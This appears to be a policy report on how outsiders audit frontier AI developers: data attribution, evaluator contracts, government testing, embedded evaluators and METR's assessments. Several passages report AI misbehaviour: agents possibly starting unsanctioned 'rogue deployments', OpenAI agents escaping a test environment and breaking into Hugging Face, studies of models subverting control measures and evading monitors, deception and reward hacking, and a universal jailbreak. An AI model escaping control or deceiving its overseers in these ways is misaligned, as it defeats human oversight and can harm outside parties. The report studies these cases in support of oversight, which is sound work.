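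An auditor could estimate a novel's effect on a model by adding the novel to a late checkpoint's training and measuring how much better the model then predicts its text. This estimate is less accurate for books that the model saw early in training. Choi and colleagues found that memorisation is strongest just after a model trains on a text and then fades, so the test would probably overstate the effect of a book that the model saw months earlier. The size of the error depends on when the model saw the book and how often, so no general accuracy figure applies.

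The cheapest option is data attribution, which estimates mathematically how much each training document contributed to an answer. A common method, the influence function, estimates the effect of removing document x from a dataset of n documents:

change in error on the answer ≈ (1/n) × g(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(x)

Here g is the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that most quickly increases the model's error on a piece of text, and H describes how the training error curves around the final weights. If the gradients for the document and the answer point in similar directions, after a correction for the curvature, the document probably helped the model give that answer. H is far too large to calculate exactly for a language model, so researchers approximate it.

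In 2017 Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang tested influence functions on a small image network. The predicted effects of removing single images had a correlation of 0.86 with the effects they measured by retraining. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, but didn't retrain models of that size to check the estimates.

Most methods do worse on large networks. Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom, who introduced the MAGIC method in 2025, wrote that existing estimates often correlated only weakly with the results of actual retraining. MAGIC raised the correlation above 0.9 when they removed a small share of the data, in tests that included fine-tuning a 2-billion-parameter model. It traces the effect of the data back through the whole training process, which takes at least as much computation as another training run for each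 answer studied. That is manageable for a fine-tuned model but impractical for a commercial model trained from scratch.

Attribution is therefore best used to produce a shortlist. An auditor could use it to pick a hundred suspicious documents out of billions, then test those with small training runs or by resuming training from a late checkpoint. A high attribution score alone is not enough evidence to accuse a developer of wrongdoing.

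### What the developer has to provide

All of these methods need some cooperation from the developer, but they need different things.

| Method | Saved records | What the auditor sees | Commitment in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot-checks | Full checkpoints, batch order, random seeds, software versions | Weights and data for the chosen segments | Data and settings before training; checkpoints before the draw |
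| Zero-knowledge proof | Every step's calculations, until the proof is ready | Only the proof and the public claim | Dataset, procedure and weights |
| Small training runs | The recipe and the data | Results, and ideally the data | The comparison, before anyone sees results |
| Late checkpoint | One full checkpoint and the later data | Results, or the checkpoint itself | A hash of the checkpoint |
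| Data attribution | Final weights and training data | Scores, and the documents behind them | Hashes of the weights and dataset |

To limit what leaves the developer's premises, Choi and colleagues suggest giving the auditor only hashes at first and running the tests on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. The auditor still needs to examine the data itself, because a developer that openly commits to a harmful dataset and trains on it correctly will pass a spot-check.

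Commitments are the hardest part to add later, because a developer that hashes its checkpoints after a complaint could have edited them first, and the hashes would match the edited versions. Anyone who wants to check a training run therefore has to arrange it before the run begins. They also have to confirm that the last checkpoint in the record is the model the company sells. They could do this by comparing its hash with the hash used in a proof of the model's answers, if the developer calculates both the same way.

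## What have outsiders been able to test under short-term agreements?

Most outside tests of commercial models start late, when the developer has a nearly finished model and a release date. The developer gives a few chosen evaluators access for some days or weeks, and they report their findings before the public release. To check the training run, an auditor would need records that the developer began keeping on the first day.

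### The usual terms

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains how the company works with outside evaluators and reprints parts of its contracts with them. Evaluators sign a non-disclosure agreement and by default get models that OpenAI intends to release. When a test needs more access, OpenAI has also provided early checkpoints, versions with fewer safeguards and the model's written-out reasoning, and has promised not to retain data. It offers to pay evaluators in money or API credits regardless of the results, though some decline payment.

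Evaluators must get OpenAI's written approval before they publish anything. OpenAI says it checks drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause it reprints doesn't limit its reasons for refusing. A developer can reasonably ask to check a draft for secrets, but it could do that with a right to remove specific facts rather than block the whole text.

The contract also makes a model's outputs, and anything the evaluator discovers by using it, confidential until OpenAI releases that model. An evaluator who found a serious danger before release could tell OpenAI but couldn't warn customers without permission. Because the definition covers separate "versions and snapshots", results from a version without safeguards could stay confidential even after the launch. Under one of the excerpts, the duty of secrecy ends after two years, except for trade secrets. The contract's terms are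 also confidential, so evaluators can't easily compare their agreements.

OpenAI used its right of approval on a review by METR in 2025. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, to learn what an attacker could do with the weights. Few outsiders could repeat that work, so OpenAI asked METR and others to review the method instead. They received a draft paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from tests of an earlier model. OpenAI would consider only suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

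METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR counts eight as adopted and one as partly addressed. In that one, METR asked for clear criteria for when a model has reached "High" capability, the level that OpenAI's safety policy treats as dangerous. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share them.

METR's discussion of this point originally mentioned differences between OpenAI's draft paper and the published version. OpenAI asked METR to remove the mention because it considers drafts confidential. METR says the approval process didn't change its conclusions, but the removal left readers with less evidence of how OpenAI had responded to the criticism.

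### How much time evaluators get

Evaluators have often had too little time to find the limits of what a model can do. METR published a preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025, the day the models were released. METR said it had tested them in a relatively short time, using only simple software to run them as agents, and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores. Its results were therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of what the models could do. The Financial Times reported the same month that OpenAI had given some testers only days, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers had found some dangerous abilities only after two months.

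Evaluators who work without the developer can take as long as they like, but they can rarely test a closed model before its release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023. METR produced 12 in partnership with the developer, and the other three covered open-weight models from DeepSeek and Qwen. METR accepts no payment for this work but does accept free use of the models.

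The UK government's AI Security Institute has had more access than most evaluators. It has been building its testing team since November 2023, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Access came slowly at first. Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had not yet let the institute test their models before release, although leading developers had backed such testing at a summit the previous November.

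Two years later the institute could test the most capable models early, but not always the version that customers would get. In April 2026 it tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. After six hours, the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of request. OpenAI said it fixed the problem and that its own outside testers confirmed the final version blocked all the verified serious attacks. But the institute could not properly test that version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

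OpenAI released the model anyway, so the public had to rely on the company's claim that the repair worked. Transformer acknowledges that the new safeguards may be sound and that OpenAI also monitors requests and bans suspicious accounts. Still, the first jailbreak took less than a working day to find, and a second attempt of the same length would have been a useful check. That short delay seems worthwhile for a model so skilled at hacking.

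### Testing by the US government

The US testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CNN reports that it has less than $15 million a year and about 30 staff. AAL-2 audits cost $1 million or more each, so its whole annual budget would pay for fewer than 15.

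In May 2026 the US government signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up a wider voluntary system. Developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order may not be read as requiring a licence or approval for new models.

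A May draft of the order allowed up to 90 days of access, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The 30 days are a maximum, so a company could hand over its model two days before its partners get it and still meet the terms.

The system covers only hacking ability, so it doesn't help anyone investigating bias or bad medical advice. The benchmarks are classified, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to qualify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that outsiders can't catch mistakes, because the NSA director both sets the standard and judges which models meet it. It recommends using federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money,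 as independent assessors.

The US government has not published even an outline of its system for voluntary AI safety tests, though the test questions themselves may need to stay secret. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported on 3 August that officials had settled the details but did not immediately say what the tests would measure or how the results would be reported. The White House still hadn't published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

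The Commerce Department's centre has also become less open. In June, officials told it to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the centre was still testing models, but that no company or federal agency was legally required to listen to it.

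By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News. Officials there had recently been told to report informally to a White House office, according to both that story and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This matters for independence because the government has its own disputes with developers. In April 2026, for example, it was in court with Anthropic over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, while the NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model.

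The centre still issues guidance on method. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on 24 November, it asked for public comments on a draft about measuring uplift (how much an AI system adds to what a person can do). Outside auditors can therefore read the centre's advice on testing a model, but not its recent results.

### Reviewing the company's own evidence

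Outsiders can also use a short engagement to check a developer's reasoning, which may reveal problems that more queries to the model would not. In May 2026, METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its evidence included a survey about how its staff used Opus 4.6.

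METR agreed with the report's conclusion but judged its evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

METR criticised the survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. METR's earlier research had also found that people struggle to answer similar questions accurately. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative.

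The effect of a missing answer depends on what the person would have said. Suppose 16 people take such a survey, 15 say the model can't replace a researcher, and one leaves the question blank. Counting the blank as a "no" changes the result from 15 out of 15 to 16 out of 16. If those people were a random sample of staff, this would lower the 95 per cent upper limit on the share of staff who disagree only from 18 to 17 per cent. But if the missing person would have said "yes", the company has removed the only dissenting answer, possibly from the employee who had used the model most. The example also shows why the sample size bothered METR, since even a unanimous survey of 16 people could miss the fact that up to about one in six staff disagree.

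METR also objected that a model could greatly speed up AI research, and add to the danger, well before it fully automated that research, which was the case Anthropic had considered.

Anthropic planned to revise its report, so METR reviewed both the original text and the expected revision, published both reviews, and told readers to prefer the review of the original. This was a sensible precaution, because if a developer can correct its mistakes before the review comes out, readers see a clean report and can't judge how careful the company was originally.

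### METR's assessment of four companies

The most ambitious short-term agreement so far covered four companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. The assessment covered the four weeks from 16 February to 16 March.

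METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but couldn't make it hard to shut down, and it expected this to change substantially within months. It ran a second exercise from August to October 2026.

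METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. This arrangement gave METR more editorial freedom than it had under earlier agreements, including the one for gpt-oss.

The weakest term let a company withdraw at any time before it approved the release of its information. If a company withdrew, METR would not reveal that it had taken part. The private reports came before that approval, so a company could read METR's criticisms before deciding whether to stay.

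Letting companies withdraw after reading their private reports could make the whole industry look safer than it is. Suppose five companies join an assessment, with risk scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the riskiest one withdraws. The average falls from 3 to 2.5, although no company has become safer. Readers also can't tell whether four companies joined and all stayed, or five joined and one left.

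An exit option can influence the result even if nobody uses it. Evaluators know that a company may leave if they press it too hard, and that they would then lose the access that the rest of their work depends on. METR says that its need for good relations with companies affected the design of the exercise, including the exit option, and its judgement calls along the way. It was fairly reluctant to challenge redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

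The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction in the report only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It says the other redactions removed some interesting supporting details but nothing important to those conclusions. Because these redactions are unmarked, readers have to trust METR's judgement about which details mattered.

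All of these pressures favour the companies. They probably didn't reverse the main conclusion, since it is unflattering to the companies and METR stands by it. They do more damage to the details. METR tried not to show which of the four companies had the weakest controls, which a regulator or a business customer would want to know.

METR defends the terms as a step towards something better, and without them it might not have persuaded four competitors to take part. It calls for clearer standards on what companies must disclose. A simple improvement would be to name every company that starts an assessment and report any that leave, without giving the reason. Some companies might then refuse to start, but the public would know which ones had refused.

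### An investigation after a breach

Even after an accident, the developer largely sets the terms of an outside investigation. OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, in the only outside investigation, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They could look into seven questions agreed in advance but couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

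### Whether developers act on what outsiders find

Even a good test does little for safety if the developer ignores the results. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, is the largest attempt to find out how often that happens. Its first author, Stephen Casper, also led the 2024 paper on the limits of black-box access.

Casper and three co-authors identified 1,120 separate findings in 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then selected the 211 adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published policies. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

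For each of the 179, they looked for a public statement in which the company described a specific and proportionate remedy and attributed it to the finding. The remedy could be a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They found no such statement in 154 cases, or 86 per cent. They also found some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

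The 86 per cent may include problems that companies fixed. A company may repair a fault without announcing it, perhaps because it doesn't want to advertise the weakness, or may announce the repair without crediting the person who found the fault. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, the share of significant findings that led to a remedy would be 57 per cent instead of 14. The study also starts from published reports, so it could miss some of the cases in which testing worked best, where an evaluator tells a developer about a fault privately and the developer repairs it before release.

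The figure is still a serious criticism, because outsiders cannot check an undocumented repair. Documentation is clearly possible, since OpenAI said publicly which outside recommendations on gpt-oss it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. METR could then compare that account with the published paper and object that one answer was incomplete.

The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concludes that AI needs similar formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing faults and following up. Follow-up is the weakest part of short-term agreements, because an evaluator's access often ends around the time of release, when the developer may still be changing the safeguards. Developers could solve much of this problem by including a retest in the original agreement, giving the evaluator a few days of access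 to the repaired version and permission to publish whether the repair worked.

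## What can evaluators working inside the companies see and publish?

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work in their offices for weeks or months. These embedded evaluators use the company's equipment and systems and can speak to its staff. They can study models that nobody outside the company has used, and can continue their work after a product goes on sale. Evaluators had made shorter visits before. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

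The longer placements followed public promises. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to "ongoing, employee-like access" for outside evaluators and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. Under a White House accord, both companies have also promised to use outside evaluators.

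### The terms at each company

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving METR access to its internal tools. It said it couldn't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so evaluators would see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Six METR staff received company computers and desks. They can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and the company can't veto their reports, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* by the journalist 春夏冬 (2026). But Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture,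 get less access and narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how models behave) and Goodfire (a company that makes tools for examining models' internals). Each has an agreed task and gets the access OpenAI thinks the task needs.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four evaluators at OpenAI |
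|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools and systems, close to what Anthropic's risk team has | Selected models, records and staff, depending on the task |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Staff | Six | Six from Apollo; OpenAI must approve each person from Transluce |
| Payment | None for METR's first assessment, apart from free use of models | None for Transluce, apart from computing, equipment and desks |
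| Publication | No company veto | Evaluators write their own reports, but Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential information |
| Recourse in a dispute | METR can tell readers that a redaction affected its findings | Transluce can do the same, and can appeal to executives and a board committee |

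The nonprofit Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz likewise concludes that OpenAI's programme does not meet Altman's pledge, though he welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators.

### What the evaluators at OpenAI can examine

Some evaluators at OpenAI have narrower access but can study the training process, which outsiders have rarely been able to do. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. According to the plan Mowshowitz quotes, METR can sample checkpoints, monitoring records and the model's recorded attempts at tasks, and can set its own priorities within that run.

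Apollo will investigate whether models try to undermine the methods people use to control them or their successors. It plans to test four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it while working inside OpenAI, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results and records of changes made during training. Apollo will publish two reports.

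These claims are specific enough for an auditor to refute. For example, one clear case in the logs would disprove the claim that no model has attempted subversion inside the company. Finding no cases would be only weak evidence for it if Apollo saw only logs selected by the same monitors that might have missed an attempt.

Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). It will have six weeks of access to a handful of models, including their unedited reasoning. At least one of these models is otherwise available only to OpenAI's staff. Transluce can ask for more access, which OpenAI may refuse, but it will publish what it requested and what OpenAI approved. Readers will therefore be able to see any refusals, which they could not do under most earlier agreements.

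The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction. If the internal model deceived its testers in 5 per cent of trials and the released model did so in 1 per cent, Transluce could publish only the 1 per cent figure. The full findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than the responsible managers would see them. But an internal model can also harm people outside OpenAI, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

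Goodfire's work is the least like an audit. Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but the other three evaluators are better sources for an independent judgement of OpenAI.

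OpenAI can also ask for time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, which is among the principles it set out in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a vulnerability that an attacker could use, but it is harder to justify for a finding that a safety test was badly designed, unless publishing the finding would reveal how to evade the test.

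### What employees can tell an evaluator

Employees often know things that are missing from the documents. But Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it (which OpenAI calls an attestation) or Apollo establishes it independently.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor failed for a week during training. Apollo could ask OpenAI to attest to the failure, or look for a gap in the monitoring records. If OpenAI refused and the records were unavailable, Apollo would have to leave the failure out of its report. It could still say that OpenAI had declined a request for attestation and explain how this limited its conclusions.

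The rule guards against relying on an engineer who misremembers or knows only part of the story, and an attestation puts the company on record. If the attestation turned out to be false, the company would find it hard to blame a misunderstood conversation. But OpenAI gets to decide whether to confirm the information that embarrasses it most. Apollo therefore needs broad access to records, because without it the option of proving a finding independently is of little use.

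NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI also limits contact with Apollo to a list of employees it approves. If anyone else contacts Apollo, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee therefore can't use this channel to report a problem without OpenAI finding out.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None of them can read staff messages on OpenAI's internal Slack. Von Arx said interviews help evaluators discover what they have overlooked. OpenAI answered that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. It added that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that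 it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

What staff may say was already a sensitive subject. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to OpenAI, an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

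The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak says that talking to METR was part of the job, but that OpenAI objected to how it was done. The three also said in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

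There is not enough public evidence to decide between these accounts. Even if OpenAI's is correct, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators, because they have seen colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute involving an evaluator. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing rules on what staff may discuss with evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who follows them.

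Korbak later argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have the same access as employees, rather than a specific task, and accused OpenAI of quietly retreating from Altman's promise. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive models and tools, chosen because they matter most for checking its safety claims. Both descriptions could be accurate, because an evaluator with a narrow task can do it thoroughly but may never learn of a problem elsewhere in the company.

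### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published the first major results from this closer access on 5 November 2026. It had investigated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the speedup came from using AI to do the research.

METR's study of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October, mostly before Anthropic announced the six-person arrangement. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, or about six person-months. Apollo's placement at OpenAI would come to 24 person-months if all six people worked on it full time.

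METR neither asked for nor received access to unreleased models, according to the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR relied on Anthropic's records of how those models performed. It had the interviews and computing records that an AAL-2 audit uses, but it did not repeat the company's tests.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. At 1.3 times the earlier rate, a year would bring less than 16 months' worth of earlier progress, instead of two years' worth.

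Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that this score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's figures for its earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

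METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if Anthropic is now working at twice its old pace, without AI it would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR called its guess substantially uncertain, but was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration.

Inside access also helped METR avoid taking staff estimates of AI speedup at face value. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait days for an experiment to run, and the experiment may fail.

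### What Anthropic removed and what readers can check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that its evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in training methods, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

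METR could say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This improved on its report about four companies earlier in the year, where most of the redactions were unmarked. Some of the new redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden.

Readers can see how the benchmark estimate changes under different assumptions. They can also run public benchmarks on Anthropic's released models to check whether progress sped up after October 2025. They can't check the scores of unreleased models. They also have to trust METR on the most important question, why progress sped up, because they can't check the evidence.

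That requires more trust than a financial audit does. Accountants follow established rules, so two of them should reach similar conclusions from the same books. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Another competent team might have settled on 1.3 instead of 2 from the same evidence.

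The researcher Ajeya Cotra had warned about this problem in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra thinks outside groups have a role in verifying companies' commitments, but argues that it is premature to talk of "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI because no settled methods exist for measuring it. Researchers can't develop good standards if they have to rely on somebody's private judgement. On this view, publishing more evidence is partly a way to find out how an audit should work.

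Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might show other laboratories how to speed up AI research. That is a stronger reason than avoiding embarrassment, because publishing such a method could worsen the risk METR was studying, but it doesn't explain why nobody else could examine the evidence in confidence.

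Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, requested the unredacted report for the committee on 27 November. On 4 December Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused, while conceding that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the report, but that it did not rule out showing it to the committee confidentially. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

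Byrne's argument is persuasive, although every additional copy increases the risk of a leak. Anthropic could instead let one or two technical advisers to the committee read the report in its London office. It could also show the evidence to a second evaluator, who would publish only an independent estimate and an explanation of any disagreement with METR. Either option would reveal less to competitors than publication, and the public would no longer have to rely on a single team.

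### The August risk report

Access to private documents was most clearly useful when METR compared two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that it might plausibly exceed 2 overall.

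METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was accurate for that indicator but misleading about how close the company was to the threshold. The measurements were also far too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2, because METR's interval for the benchmark trend ran from 1.5 to 2.8.

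METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The timing suggests METR's work may have contributed, but Anthropic did not attribute the decision to METR in that explanation.

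### The evaluators' own conditions

In September, before either company had announced its terms, more than 100 people signed an open letter about what embedded evaluators need. The signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and several people from the organisations that now work inside OpenAI. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists as conditions independent evaluators, a range of organisations and expertise, openness about methods and terms, protection from retaliation, and the same access as highly privileged employees.

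Anthropic and OpenAI both use several organisations, so they largely meet the condition about range. Anthropic comes closer than OpenAI to meeting the condition about access. It could still decline individual requests during METR's assessment, though METR got more access than it had expected. OpenAI's evaluators don't have general access to its systems and can't freely choose which employees they talk to.

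The letter's signatories would let companies redact material only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. The right METR describes was much broader, allowing Anthropic to redact any non-public information, though Anthropic could argue that its actual redactions met the signatories' test because they concerned valuable research methods. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI also covers "other non-public information", and its ban on results from internal-only models goes well beyond anything in the letter.

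OpenAI does better on the letter's demand that evaluators be able to communicate directly with a company's board. Transluce can take a complaint about access or redactions to the Safety and Security Committee if executives don't resolve it, or raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee oversees OpenAI but is part of its governance, not an outside body.

Protection from retaliation is the weakest area. The signatories want funding that continues after an unflattering report and protection from lawsuits. Transluce lists neither among its terms. METR acknowledged in its Anthropic assessment that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

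The Forum also maintains AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluators. METR used it early, for its report on four companies, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. If every evaluator reported its terms in the same format, readers could compare the agreements without reading a separate blog post for each. They could also learn from these reports that a company had withheld evidence, but they still wouldn't be able to examine that evidence.

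*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI policy research institute GovAI, goes further on timing, recommending continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every quarter. METR's ongoing placement at Anthropic could meet that standard if the reports continue. Transluce's six-week assessment was too short to meet it, though Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller one in early 2027.

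### Can METR act as a check on Anthropic?

In September, soon after Amodei made his promise, the writer SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under that standard.

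METR manages conflicts of interest mainly by disclosing them and having other staff review the work. During the Anthropic assessment, one team member had discussed a job with the company, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. As in its earlier evaluations, METR took no payment from the company.

METR's criticism of the August risk report is some evidence that it was willing to embarrass Anthropic despite these ties, but readers can't tell whether it softened or left out other criticism. Stricter rules on such ties would reduce that doubt, but would also exclude many of the people who know enough about training large models to do the work. Temporarily barring evaluators from taking jobs at the companies they assess would be more practical than banning friendships.

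Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. A bank supervisor works for a regulator that can impose penalties, but METR has only what Anthropic agrees to give it. For example, METR had planned to check in its assessment how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, and METR could only tell its readers that this had happened.

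## Which laws and official pledges open AI systems to auditors?

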